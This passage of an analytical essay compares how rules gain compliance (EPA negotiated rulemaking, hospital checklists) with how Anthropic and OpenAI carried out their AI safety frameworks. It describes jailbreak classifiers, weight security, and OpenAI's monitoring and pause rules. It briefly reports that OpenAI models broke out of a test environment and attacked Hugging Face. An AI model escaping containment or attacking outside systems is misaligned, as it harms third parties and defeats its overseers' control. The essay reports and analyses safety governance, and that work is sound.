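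Coglianese (1997), in *Assessing Consensus*, tested both promises, mainly at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which had used the procedure most. An earlier study by Kerwin and Furlong had found that four negotiated rules took an average of 778 days, compared with 1,108 days for the agency's substantial rules in general. Coglianese looked at all twelve negotiated rules that the EPA had completed by the end of 1996 and found an average of 1,013 days. Including three unfinished rules, as if the agency had completed them that December, raised the average to 1,129 days and eliminated the time saving. An early EPA report also noted that managers spent far more time on these negotiations than they normally would on a single rule.

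Supporters had also claimed that 80% of EPA rules usually led to lawsuits and that negotiation lowered this rate. Coglianese traced this figure to speeches by a former head of the agency and found no analysis behind it. Six of the twelve negotiated rules ended up in court, a higher rate than Coglianese found for EPA rules overall.

One of these disputes was over a rule on cleaner petrol. A trade report had described the committee's agreement as nearly "litigation-proof". Within ten days of the final rule's publication, the American Petroleum Institute, a committee member, sued over a plan to publish information about individual refiners. An association of fuel hauliers, which had no representative on the committee, sued because the rule made its members liable if the fuel they carried did not meet the standards.

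Philip Harter, a lawyer who had done more than anyone to develop the procedure, called Coglianese's analysis "fundamentally flawed". He pointed out, for example, that Congress had delayed one of the slowest rules by amending the Clean Air Act during the negotiations. Coglianese replied that ordinary rules suffer such outside delays too. Harter had also told Congress that nobody had ever challenged a negotiated rule in court if the agency issued it as agreed. Coglianese answered that outsiders had sued over rules that the negotiators found acceptable. Four years later, he continued the argument in *Assessing the Advocacy of Negotiated Rulemaking* (2001).

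Laura Langbein and Cornelius Kerwin interviewed people who had taken part in EPA rulemaking. Participants in negotiated rulemaking thought better of both the process and the resulting rule than participants in conventional rulemaking did. People may simply be inclined to approve of a text they have spent months on, but the legitimacy mechanism would also predict this difference.

None of these researchers measured compliance, and lawsuits don't show it, because a company can obey a rule it challenged in court or neglect one it accepted. Their dispute is therefore better evidence of how long negotiation takes, which would be a long time relative to how often AI frameworks change. A committee that began work when Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, and took the EPA's average of 1,013 days, would have finished at the end of June 2026, by which time Anthropic had replaced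 its policy several times.

### Comments that change nothing, and comments that weaken the rule

In Vietnam, firms' comments led directly to only three changes in the regulation, but asking for comments still seems to have had an effect. A cynical AI developer might conclude that it only needs to appear to listen.

This would probably not work for long inside an AI company. The Vietnamese firms were mostly small businesses with little access to policymaking. They commented once, then received a report listing the changes and responding to some of the comments. Engineers at an AI company can compare the draft with the final text, discuss it with colleagues, and remember the outcome when the next version arrives.

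There is little direct evidence on this point. Malesky and Taussig had planned to vary how the government responded to comments, but too few firms made substantive ones. The Brown University experiment cannot show whether an ignored vote does more harm than no vote at all, because every student voted.

Consultation can also fail in the opposite way, by letting the people bound by a rule weaken it. Between two drafts, the Vietnamese ministry allowed a water tap where it had required a washing basin, and reduced the no-welding zone around chemical stores from 20 metres to 15. Few of its changes came from firms' comments, but these two show why a weakened rule is hard to recognise. A tap probably rinses off chemicals as well as a basin does, for less money, but a fire engineer would have to judge whether 15 metres is as safe as 20. A firm may ask for the shorter distance because it knows it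 is as safe, or just because it wants the space.

Consultation can improve a rule or weaken it. Both changes make the rule easier to follow, so compliance alone isn't enough to tell which one happened. Suppose a strict weapons filter stops 90% of dangerous requests, and 60% of product teams install it. After a consultation, the company adopts a milder filter that stops 50%, and 90% of teams install it. If every team receives the same number of dangerous requests, the share of those requests blocked across the company falls from 54% to 45%, even though compliance rises by half.

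The danger is greater when most of the comments come from one side. Earlier research that Malesky and Taussig cite found that business comments were more likely than others to change American regulations. AI developers have the test results, the specialist staff and a direct financial interest, so they can easily dominate an open consultation. The drafters of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI faced this problem.

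### Whom to ask, when, and about what

Drafters of a framework should first consult the people whose cooperation it needs and whose difficulties they can't guess. For the weapons filter, these include the reviewer who checks blocked accounts, the product lead and the cloud partners. The fuel hauliers' lawsuit shows what can happen when a rule burdens people who had no say in it. Someone also has to speak for the public, who would suffer if the rule became weaker and are unlikely to hear about the draft.

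An open invitation tends to attract people with strong views and time to spare. Malesky and Taussig instead listed relevant firms and approached them, and a developer could similarly pick some of its reviewers at random. It is less clear whether people who were not consulted think better of a rule because their peers were. Malesky and Taussig tested this in an online survey experiment (*How do firms feel about participation by their peers*, 2019). Learning that other firms had taken part improved firms' views of the state's authority to regulate, but not of the regulation itself.

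Timing affects how much a comment can achieve. Before the company fixes its budget and launch dates, product staff can say how long a test would take. A wider group can then comment on a written draft, which takes much less of their time than negotiating one from scratch. Most of the Vietnamese firms had nothing usable to suggest, even with a list of eleven specific clauses in front of them. A company that shows staff the draft only a week before it takes effect is just announcing the policy.

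Whether the framework stays strict depends mostly on what the company consults people about. Product staff know which customers a filter turns away and how much it slows the service. They have no special knowledge of how much help with a weapon is too much, and they have a commercial reason to prefer a high threshold. The company can let specialists set the threshold, have outsiders check their work, and consult widely on how to carry out the safeguards. This also keeps most of the dangerous information secret, because a reviewer can say how many accounts she can check properly in a day without knowing which steps towards a weapon the model can help with.

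Some decisions, such as where to set the filter's cut-off score, involve both kinds of question. The specialists could set the minimum share of test attacks that the filter has to stop, and the product team could propose ways to reduce false alarms without falling below that minimum.

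## Safety measures in hospitals, with and without local support

The experiments on consultation measured whether people followed a rule. Hospitals also count deaths and infections, so medical researchers can check whether following a rule helped patients. Health systems have introduced two expert-designed safety measures, a surgical checklist and a programme to prevent catheter infections, in quite different ways. None of the studies of these measures cleanly isolates the effect of local support, but they are the closest well-measured parallel to an AI safety framework, which a few specialists write and many other people have to carry out.

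### One checklist, introduced three ways

The World Health Organization's checklist for surgery has 19 items. The surgical team goes through them aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut, and before the patient leaves the operating room. Among other things, team members introduce themselves, confirm who the patient is and where they will operate, check that any antibiotics were given on time, and count the needles and sponges at the end.

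Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, tested a checklist in eight hospitals, in cities from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania. They compared 3,733 patients who had surgery before the hospitals introduced the checklist with 3,955 who had surgery afterwards. The in-hospital death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share of patients with a major complication fell from 11.0% to 7.0%.

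Every hospital in the study had local support, because the organisers required each one to provide an investigator to lead the project and the backing of its administration. The local team fitted the list into the hospital's routine and taught it to staff, and the organisers visited each site. Since no hospital went without this help, the study can't show how much difference it made.

It is also unclear which part of the checklist worked. Haynes and colleagues tracked six safety steps, and the share of patients who received all six rose from 34% to 57%. But at one hospital in a high-income country, the share stayed at 94% while complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. The team briefings, which nobody could measure, may have helped, or the cause may have been something other than the checklist.

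From July 2010, Ontario's health ministry required hospitals to report how often they used a surgical checklist, and it published the figures. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared operations at 101 hospitals during three-month periods before and after the checklist was introduced. The risk of death, adjusted for differences between patients, went from 0.71% to 0.65%, a change small enough to be due to chance. The complication rate barely changed, from 3.86% to 3.82%.

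Ninety-seven of the 101 Ontario hospitals did support the checklist, through an educational programme or some other special effort to introduce it. But the ministry did not require formal team training, and each hospital introduced the checklist in its own way.

South Carolina made the checklist voluntary and offered much more help. The organisers invited every hospital in the state, according to *WHO Surgical Safety Checklist reduces postsurgical deaths* in Becker's ASC Review. Hospitals generally followed twelve steps, including getting staff buy-in, as Patient Safety Solutions' *What’s New in the Patient Safety World* describes. Haynes was also the lead author of the evaluation, *Mortality Trends After a Voluntary Checklist-based Surgical Safety Collaborative* (2017), which compared the 14 hospitals that completed the programme by the end of 2013 with the state's 44 others.

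| | Eight hospitals | Ontario | South Carolina |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the checklist arrived | Pilot project with a local leader and management support | Public reporting rule, with training left to each hospital | Voluntary twelve-step programme |
| Comparison | Same operating rooms before and after | Same hospitals before and after | Hospitals that finished the programme and all others |
| Size | 7,688 patients | 215,711 operations | 58 hospitals |
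| Deaths before | 1.5% | 0.71% | 3.38% (others 3.50%) |
| Deaths after | 0.8% | 0.65% | 2.84% (others 3.71%) |

The death rates differ so much partly because the two sets of figures cover different kinds of patients. About 61% of the Ontario operations were day surgery, which is rarely fatal, while the South Carolina figures include only patients who stayed in hospital.

In South Carolina, the death rate fell by 0.54 percentage points at the hospitals that finished the programme and rose by 0.21 points at the others. The gap between these changes is 0.75 points, which the researchers reported as a 22% difference. Comparing the changes removes any trend that affected all the state's hospitals equally, and the two groups had followed similar trends before the programme began.

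Results elsewhere are mixed too. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved* reviewed 25 studies and found inconsistent improvements in adverse events after surgery. But Scotland saw a large improvement while its hospitals were adopting the checklist. Its surgical death rate had been almost flat, then fell by 0.069 percentage points a year during that period, according to *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*. Patients who did not have surgery showed no such trend. The checklist was part of a broader Scottish safety strategy, so the improvement can't be attributed to the checklist alone.

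### Catheter infections in Michigan and England

A central line is a tube that doctors insert into a large vein to give drugs or monitor a patient. Bacteria can enter the blood along the tube, and for decades doctors regarded these infections as unavoidable. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University disagreed and put together a short list of practices for doctors: washing their hands, cleaning the skin with an antiseptic called chlorhexidine, using full sterile coverings, avoiding the vein in the groin, and removing lines that the patient no longer needs.

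Pronovost, Needham and colleagues (2006) tested the approach in 103 intensive care units, mostly in Michigan (*An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU*). The average rate fell from 7.7 infections per 1,000 days of catheter use to 1.4 after 16 to 18 months. The median rate fell from 2.7 to zero within three months, so a minority of units with very high rates must have raised the starting average.

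The Michigan programme included much more than a checklist. Nurses had the authority to enforce the practices, and each unit had a cart with the right equipment. Staff from all units met every six months for workshops, joined regular conference calls, and could compare their infection rates with other units'.

Pronovost and colleagues had no control group, but later studies did. One compared 95 of the participating hospitals with 364 others in the region. Deaths in hospital fell more in the participating hospitals, but deaths within 30 days did not fall significantly more. In a randomised trial outside Michigan, hospitals that used the programme improved faster than the general trend, so the effect was probably real. However, the trial tested the whole programme and can't separate the effect of the checklist from that of the support around it.

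England tried to repeat this success with Matching Michigan, which a government body, the National Patient Safety Agency, ran from April 2009 to March 2011. Nearly all of the country's adult intensive care units took part. They joined in four groups, one after another, so that units still waiting to join could be compared with those already taking part.

Infection rates fell during the programme, but Bion, Richardson and colleagues (2012) concluded in their evaluation, *‘Matching Michigan’*, that the improvement was probably part of a wider trend. The first group of adult units started at 3.7 infections per 1,000 catheter days, and the final rate across all adult units was 1.48, close to Michigan's. But each new group joined with a rate about as low as the previous group had reached in the programme. Infections that patients had picked up outside intensive care, which the programme did not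 target, fell just as fast.

### How staff can tick a list and change nothing

The usual explanation for such disappointments is that people can complete a checklist without changing how they work. Atul Gawande, a surgeon who helped design the surgical checklist, said that lists won't save lives "if surgical teams treat them as just ticking a box" (Harvard press release, carried by Medical Xpress, 2017). On this view, a respected local leader, training, and regular feedback make staff take the steps seriously.

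Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues (2013), in *Explaining Matching Michigan*, looked for this mechanism in English intensive care. They spent about 910 hours observing 19 units, 17 of which had joined the programme, and interviewed 98 staff. Staff in one of the 17 units thought the programme had transformed their work. Staff in five said it had boosted efforts they were already making, and staff in the other eleven gave it little credit.

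Staff in only eight of the 17 units understood that they were meant to use the checklist while inserting the line, and only two units did so consistently. Others filled it in afterwards as a record. The programme had also asked each unit to form a safety team of doctors, nurses and a senior executive. In most units this team existed only in name or worked poorly, and one team met only by email.

In the transformed unit, staff had assumed they had few infections until they started counting and found many. A young senior doctor then persuaded his colleagues to follow the new practices themselves. He asked experienced nurses to watch each insertion, including his own, and interrupt if they saw a mistake. In another unit, by contrast, a junior doctor described a senior colleague who used only gloves and would not let trainees do it any other way.

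Many staff disliked that the programme came from a government agency. One senior doctor complained that it had been "dumped on top of us from above", and would have preferred a professional society to introduce the same practices after a consultation. In another unit, someone crossed out the programme's name on a file and wrote "Exceeding Michigan". The organisers had appointed a prominent intensive care doctor and a senior nurse to lead the programme, but this did not overcome the distrust.

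Dixon-Woods and colleagues thought that agreement among a unit's senior doctors and nurses was perhaps the most important influence on how the unit responded to the programme. A weakness of their three categories is that they are based on whether staff gave the programme credit, so a unit with excellent practice could still be classed as low-impact. Staff followed most of the recommended practices in every unit the researchers visited, including the two that had not joined the programme.

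The need for local support also varies by item. Chopra and Shojania (2012), in *Recipes for checklists and bundles*, separate technical items from those that depend on people's engagement. Persuading a hospital to buy only chlorhexidine may take effort, but afterwards every doctor uses it because there is nothing else on the shelf. But a nurse challenging a senior doctor's technique needs support every time. Chopra and Shojania suspected that the technical items had produced most of the reduction in catheter infections, and that better teamwork may have been a side effect.

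### Four other explanations

The strong English trend casts doubt on the view that staff must welcome a measure before it can work. English units began Matching Michigan with less than half of Michigan's starting infection rate. The government had been promoting nearly the same practices since 2007, along with inspections and compulsory reporting of some infections, and staff widely resented this pressure as harsh. Infections had already fallen before the programme began, and these unpopular policies are a plausible part of the cause, though it is hard to say how much they contributed.

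Bloodstream infections may also have fallen less than reported, because doctors find them by testing blood and may test less often once they believe they have solved the problem. Chopra and Shojania thought this a plausible explanation of the English figures. *Bloodstream Infections in Critical Care Units in England* describes how units varied greatly in detecting and reporting infections, which led England to set up a standard national system. The surgical studies are more reliable on this point because deaths are much harder to miscount.

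The Ontario study may have lacked the statistical power to detect a fall in deaths. Urbach and colleagues argued that more than 200,000 operations were enough to rule this out, and they are right for an effect as large as the one in the eight hospitals. However, their estimate of the change in the odds of death ranges from a 20% fall to a 3% rise, so a worthwhile fall of 10% or 15% is still possible. South Carolina's 22% fall is just outside that range and has its own margin of error, so the two results may be closer than they look.

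Ontario may also have had less to gain than the poorer hospitals that produced much of the original study's overall improvement. In that study's four high-income hospitals, the death rate fell only from 0.9% to 0.6%, which could have been chance.

Ontario's hospitals reported using the checklist in at least 98% of operations after June 2010. Such figures may be too high, as suggested by the title of The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*, which carried remarks by Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health. The gap between reported and actual use could be large. At a hospital in the Netherlands, staff fully completed the checklist in only 39% of operations after it became compulsory.

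At the Dutch hospital, the odds of death fell by 77% for patients whose checklist was complete and rose by 57% for patients whose staff had not filled it in. Urbach and colleagues suspected that the patients in these groups differed, so the gap may not be due to the checklist alone. A team rushing to save someone who is bleeding to death may skip the checklist, and that patient is more likely to die whether or not the team completes it.

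If Ontario's staff skipped or rushed steps, box-ticking could explain the disappointing result. But nobody observed the operations, so the checklist may instead be less effective than its designers hoped. Urbach and colleagues also tested whether enthusiasm mattered, assuming that hospitals which adopted the checklist early were keener on it. These hospitals improved no more than late adopters. Adoption date is a crude measure of enthusiasm, but the result provides no evidence that local support made the checklist more effective.

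The main worry about the South Carolina result is self-selection. A hospital that volunteers for a twelve-step programme and completes it probably has capable managers and stable staff, and it may also be improving in other ways. The researchers also grouped hospitals by whether they had finished the programme. A hospital that joined, ran into trouble and gave up would count in the comparison group, which makes the programme look better than it was. More than a quarter of the 0.75-point gap comes from a rise in deaths at the comparison hospitals, and that rise could be due to chance.

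No study in either group randomly assigned some hospitals to receive the list alone and others to receive it with training and local leadership, a comparison that would settle whether the support is needed. The randomised trial of the Michigan programme is good evidence that a well-supported package can work, and the English observations make it plausible that local leaders matter. Neither shows that a list will fail without them.

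### What carries over to AI developers

Ontario's compliance figures are probably the most useful warning for AI safety frameworks. A developer can truthfully report that it ran every test its framework requires, even if its staff rushed the tests and hardly looked at the results. People reading the report couldn't tell whether the staff had tested carefully.

AI safety measures can also be divided into technical items and those that need engagement. A weapons filter that screens every request is like the chlorhexidine on the shelf, because product teams use it without deciding anything. Eliciting a model's full ability is more like the nurse watching the doctor's hands, because it depends on someone being thorough and willing to tell a more powerful colleague that the result is bad. Training and support from senior leaders would probably help most with tasks like this. An executive who accepts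 that an evaluation lead can stop his favourite launch is doing roughly what the doctor in the transformed unit did.

Staff in English units who believed they had already solved the problem had little patience for another programme. Infection data changed minds when staff believed the numbers, but those who did not dismissed high rates as bad data. Product teams that have built one filter may feel the same impatience with the fifth revised framework in a year, unless they see results they trust.

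The biggest difference between hospital safety measures and AI safety frameworks is that hospitals can count the harm they are trying to prevent. Even with roughly 1,500 deaths in Ontario's records, researchers could not tell whether a 9% fall in the death rate was real, and none of the province's hospitals had a significant change in its own rate. AI safety frameworks target catastrophes that may never have happened. If good safeguards hypothetically cut the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 2% to 1%, the probability of ten years without one would rise from 82% (0.98¹⁰) to 90% (0.99¹⁰). A decade without a catastrophe would therefore provide almost no evidence about whether the safeguards worked.

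Developers therefore have to measure intermediate steps, such as the share of test attacks that a filter stops. Hospitals do this too when they check whether doctors wash their hands, but separate research has shown that clean hands and chlorhexidine prevent infections. Nobody has comparable evidence that stopping a given share of test attacks prevents a given share of real ones. Attackers also look for ways around filters, so a safeguard that worked last year may not work now.

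Hospitals and AI developers also face different incentives. The surgical checklist was cheap, and hospitals introduced it within a month. A surgeon who skips it may lose a patient she has met. An AI developer that holds back a finished model loses revenue and perhaps its lead, and the people it protects are strangers who will never know. It is easier for a doctor to inspire colleagues to wear masks than for a manager to persuade staff to give up a launch. The hospital studies don't include a comparable decision, so they can't show whether local support would be enough to make a developer hold back a model.

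Finally, the medical researchers could compare dozens or hundreds of hospitals that used much the same list. Only about a dozen AI developers have published frameworks, and each wrote its own. If one developer does better than the others, it will be hard to tell whether the cause was its framework, its staff or luck.

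## Getting a framework carried out inside the company that wrote it

In May 2025, Anthropic switched on AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of safeguards it had first described in its 2023 policy. ASL-3 consists of a deployment standard, which mainly concerns people with modest resources who want help with chemical or biological weapons, and a security standard for protecting the model's weights. This is probably the best-documented case of an AI company carrying out its own framework.

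Most of the detail comes from Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea of safety frameworks. He began advising Anthropic on its policy about a year after the company adopted it, and joined full-time in January 2025. He is an insider with a stake in the account. He led the drafting of the version that replaced the ASL-3-era policy in February 2026, which gave him reason both to stress the old version's faults and to show that such policies can work. Anthropic's dated policy records confirm parts of the story, but they come from the same company. Outsiders can verify that the filters exist and try to break them, but they have no way to check who persuaded whom to build them.

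### Someone to own the work

Interviews from before most safety frameworks existed help explain why a policy needs an owner. Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality*, interviewed people working on responsible AI in industry and found that a company's structure and culture could support or hinder their efforts. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, studied technology workers whose job was to bring ethics into product development. They found that policies, practices and outcomes were disconnected from one another, and described three barriers to this work. Product launches took priority, ethics was hard to express in the metrics that companies reward, and frequent reorganisations cut staff off from the colleagues and knowledge they relied on. Workers who raised problems often took a personal risk.

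These workers dealt with a wide range of ethical concerns, and few could cite anything as specific as a capability threshold. But the barriers seem likely to affect anyone who needs help from teams they do not manage.

At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer was in charge of the policy. Karnofsky, who reported to the officer, describes meeting regularly with people in many departments and having a say in any decision that might weaken the safeguards. He also helped teams that were unsure what the policy required of them. The work crossed too many reporting lines for any one department head to direct all of it.

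OpenAI divides the responsibility differently. Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. A separate preparedness team assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them.

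Accounts differ on whether that team still exists. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded it at the end of July, as part of a streamlining before a planned stock market listing. The company denied this the next day. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) sets out both versions, which agree that responsibility is now split by subject, with separate leads for areas such as cybersecurity and biology. OpenAI says that the team still exists and that the leads all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. Constantin originally wrote that no single team now had the whole picture.

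Both arrangements have advantages. A biology lead who sits with the biology researchers will probably hear about a worrying result sooner than a central team would. But she may depend on a manager who wants the model to launch, and she is badly placed to judge whether the next ten engineers should work on biology or cybersecurity. Jain could settle such questions if she has the time and authority, but the public statements reveal little about whether she does.

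The turnover is easier to establish. According to Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli*, the team's head, Dylan Scandinaro, had joined from Anthropic only in February and then moved to work on AI systems that improve themselves. OpenAI had also dissolved three other teams concerned with long-term risk or the company's mission over the previous two years. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) lists the safety leader Johannes Heidecke among several senior people who had recently left. Even if the team was not closed, as OpenAI says, and every task was reassigned, an engineer who knew in June whom to ask about an exemption may not have known in August. This is the third barrier in Ali and colleagues' study.

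### Dividing up the tasks

The ASL-3 filter began as a research problem. Anthropic's researchers prioritized classifiers that could withstand jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules), and Karnofsky thinks they did so largely because the policy required it.

After that, the company needed help from engineers, the staff who handled complaints and exemptions, and the staff who dealt with its cloud partners. The engineers had to keep the filter cheap to run and update the surrounding systems whenever the researchers improved the classifiers. Many of these people had other priorities and their own views about what was dangerous.

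Karnofsky believes the filter advanced because everyone knew it was a public goal that the leadership supported. A team that put off its part could expect objections, and someone might take the matter to a senior manager, so the policy raised the odds that each task would get done. Without the policy, he thinks, some teams would have made an effort and others would not, and the filter would have been weak because so many parts had to work.

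The company's own records fit this explanation. Anthropic (2026), in the log it keeps of changes to the policy, reproduces a nonbinding plan from October 2024, seven months before the safeguards took effect. It had four layers:

- controls on who gets access to a model with adjusted safeguards
- classifiers that check requests and answers as the model produces them
- slower monitoring that examines suspicious exchanges in more depth
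- a procedure for finding and patching new jailbreaks quickly

But neither the plan nor Karnofsky can show what would have happened without the policy. Anthropic (2026) mentions in its post on version 3.0 that some other companies have built similar filters against biological weapons. Perhaps they followed Anthropic's example, or perhaps any developer worried about lawsuits and its reputation would have built one anyway. Karnofsky compares Anthropic with an imagined version of itself without the policy. He is well placed to do so, but nobody else can check the comparison.

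The security standard went less smoothly because staff disagreed about what it required. Some thought that even a technically skilled employee with authorised access to the weights should be unable to steal them, while others thought the standard did not cover such people. Karnofsky considers the stricter goal unrealistic in the time available. He thinks the company probably met the less strict goal even without its main new measure, a limit on how quickly data can leave its systems. Because models are large, this limit makes them slow to copy out.

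The log supports his description of the confusion. Until May 2025, the policy explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, so staff who read the standard strictly had some basis in the text. On 14 May, the same month ASL-3 took effect, Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude sophisticated insiders generally, and called the revision minor. This settled the argument in favor of the easier reading, but an outsider can't tell whether Anthropic was clarifying what it had always meant or weakening a standard it was about to miss.

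The filter may also have had an advantage because its goal is easier to test. Engineers can see whether attackers get past it, and each successful attack shows them what to fix. It is much harder to find out whether a skilled employee could steal the weights, so two people can disagree about it for months without either being proved wrong.

### Paying for it

Anthropic judged that it had carried out ASL-3 at reasonable cost, but gave no figure. Karnofsky is unsure whether the filter was worth all the effort. A framework gives priority to what it names over what it leaves out, and Karnofsky worries that concentrating on theft of the weights drew attention away from many small, unglamorous security improvements that would have helped against a wider range of attacks.

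OpenAI extended its monitoring to many more of its own training runs and tests after some of its models broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Classifiers inspect a model's internal activity at every token, the small piece of text it produces at each step. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine what the model did and the reasoning it recorded.

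Reports differ on how much computing power the monitoring adds. The Straits Times' *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack* put it at 20% more computing power, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, called it a fifth of the machine. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports more precisely that the monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the inference computing that OpenAI monitors, where inference means running a model rather than adjusting its weights. If the monitored work took up a hypothetical 30% of the company's computing power, the extra computing would equal 6% of the total. That is still a great deal of money at OpenAI's scale, and the share varies between kinds of work.

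Delay may have been a greater burden. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. According to Help Net Security, the stricter security rules took substantial engineering work and significantly delayed research. Amelia Glaese, the company's vice president of research and safety, said in Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* that until the training runs meet the requirements, people "are unable to proceed with their workloads".

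This rule addresses the problem of launches taking priority by giving researchers who want to train a model their own reason to finish the security work. It could have left safety researchers short of computing power, since they need the same systems, but OpenAI moved their work to the secured environments first.

OpenAI had monitored some high-risk work before July, but Constantin reports that the monitoring was not running on the model that escaped. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI therefore had the safeguard but misjudged where to use it. Monitoring only the most dangerous models saves money, but it works only if the company can tell which models those are.

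### Exceptions, records and disputes

In 2024, Anthropic planned to decide which partners to exempt from the filter by considering how trustworthy each partner was overall and whether the proposed use was beneficial. Both criteria leave room for judgement, and a large customer's account manager may argue for an exemption.

Karnofsky describes how reporting on safeguards became an unexpected check on these decisions. When Anthropic activated ASL-3, it wrote a report for its board and the public on why it believed it met the standard. Staff had to collect information from across the company, and learned where the safeguards were weakest and which ones the argument depended on most. Afterwards, when someone proposed a new exemption or a change to the classifiers, colleagues often pointed out that the company would have to explain it in the next update.

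The report discouraged changes that would look bad in print without forbidding any, so staff could still make changes they could defend. This probably works better than publishing a compliance rate, as Ontario's hospitals did, because a team can reach 98% compliance by ticking boxes but has to give reasons in a written argument. The effect depends on someone outside the company reading the next update closely enough to notice what changed.

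Anthropic has also published a list of four failures of its own, which it found when it reviewed its first year under the policy in October 2024.

| What went wrong | What Anthropic did about it |
|---|---|
| It finished a round of tests three days after the three-month deadline | Extended the interval to six months |
| It replaced the tasks in one test without updating the policy, which may have required an update | Reworded the policy |
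| Some tests left out basic ways of drawing out a model's ability, such as letting it reason step by step | Began tracking such gaps |
| Tests in one area were not designed to provide the safety margin in the policy | Noted in the new policy that it could not yet predict the margin confidently |

Anthropic judged that none of the four failures posed more than minimal risk. The missed deadline was harmless, and the extra days improved the tests. The third failure looks more serious, since a weak test can make a dangerous model seem safe. In three of the four cases, the company changed the text of the policy. That is sometimes sensible, such as when a rule forces staff to rush their tests, but a company that always does this will end up with a policy that describes whatever it already does.

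Even so, the list is modest evidence that people were using the policy, because a company that had adopted its framework only for show would have no reason to count how many days late a test was.

A meeting with the policy's owner won't settle every dispute, particularly if an employee believes the owner is wrong. In March 2026 Anthropic published a revised policy on reporting violations of its framework and protecting those who report them. The revision added reporting channels and a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a violation. The informal route could be important because an employee who is only half sure has a lot to lose by making a formal accusation. The number of people who have used either route is not public.

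OpenAI's monitoring has a stricter rule for urgent cases. The company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of suspicious activity. If a likely breach of a critical security boundary is escalated to the safety, security and research teams, they have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity, Help Net Security reports. Nobody has to prove that the breach is real first. The rule is tolerable because a mistaken pause usually means losing hours of work on one task.

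### When crossing a threshold would be ruinous

Pausing the whole company by mistake would be more serious. Anthropic's old policy left the safety levels above ASL-3 largely undefined, but staff generally understood them to require protection against state-backed attackers. Anthropic's leaders thought their models had a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build this protection in that time except by pausing development, perhaps for years, or by restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be similar.

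He says this affected how people assessed the models. Declaring that a model had crossed one of these thresholds could have greatly damaged the company, with little visible benefit to the public if its rivals carried on. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that the models were still below the thresholds, or that the safeguards would be ready. He does not think the company reached any unreasonable conclusions, but he wanted to remove the pressure.

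A simple calculation shows how this could happen without anyone lying. Let p be the probability, in the staff's judgement, that a model has crossed the threshold. Let C be the company's loss from declaring the threshold crossed, and H its loss from staying silent about a model that really has crossed it, including lawsuits, lost trust and whatever harm its managers care about. A company that minimizes its expected loss will declare the threshold crossed only if p × H is greater than C, which means p must exceed C/H.

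Suppose a company would suffer 10 units of harm if its model had crossed the framework's threshold and it did not act. If the required safeguard costs 1 unit, the company acts once it thinks there is more than a 10% chance that the model has crossed the threshold. If the safeguard costs 8 units, it waits until the chance exceeds 80%. If an ambiguous test leaves the chance at 40%, the same honest managers would apply the first safeguard but ask for more evidence before applying the more expensive one. Because the company counts only the harm it feels itself, it will usually ask for more evidence than the public would want.

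Anthropic's behaviour at three kinds of threshold roughly fits this pattern.

| Threshold | What crossing it required | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with modest expertise to make chemical or biological weapons | ASL-3, at a cost the company later called reasonable | Applied the safeguards while still unsure that they were necessary |
| Fully automating the work of an entry-level AI researcher | A written case on the risk that the model pursues harmful goals of its own, and how the company had reduced it | Found in February 2026 that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed, but published a risk report anyway |
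| Higher levels of ability in weapons and AI research | Probably protection against state-backed attackers | Rewrote the policy before any model reached them |

In the middle case, Anthropic admitted that it was becoming harder to rule out this threshold confidently, and that doing so took more subjective judgement than it would like. When it launched the previous model, it had promised to write these reports whether or not the threshold had been crossed, so the decision about the threshold mattered less. Anthropic could do this because a report takes few resources to produce. At the highest thresholds, the evidence of pressure comes mostly from Karnofsky's own account, because Anthropic dropped its promise to pause before it had to make that decision.

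OpenAI's experience with Astra suggests that a company will sometimes declare a threshold crossed, even when doing so is expensive, rather than find a reason not to. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model was the first to meet the company's "critical" level for cybersecurity. It had already suspended much of the work on Astra in August because the model might meet that level.

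But the burden of responding, C, was bearable, though large. OpenAI could bring its systems up to the new standard and then release Astra with stronger safeguards. The July attack had also raised H by making silence riskier, because the company's reputation would have been hard to repair after another incident involving a model it had called safe.

### Targets that a company sets for itself

Karnofsky concludes that a target drives work best when it is both ambitious and achievable, as the filter was. The security standard was either not very ambitious or out of reach, depending on how it was read. Protection against states was nowhere near achievable, and he noticed that the urgency of the ASL-3 work disappeared. Staff could gamble on long shots that would probably waste resources, or make ordinary improvements and hope that the deadline never came.

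He traces the problem to how he and the other drafters chose the targets. They asked what would make the risk low and assumed that companies would object to anything impossible. He had also expected the policies to be easier to revise than Anthropic's turned out to be. For the new version, his team instead asked who would have to be involved in each goal and whether those people thought they could achieve it. This approach resembles Elmore's backward mapping and also consults implementers.

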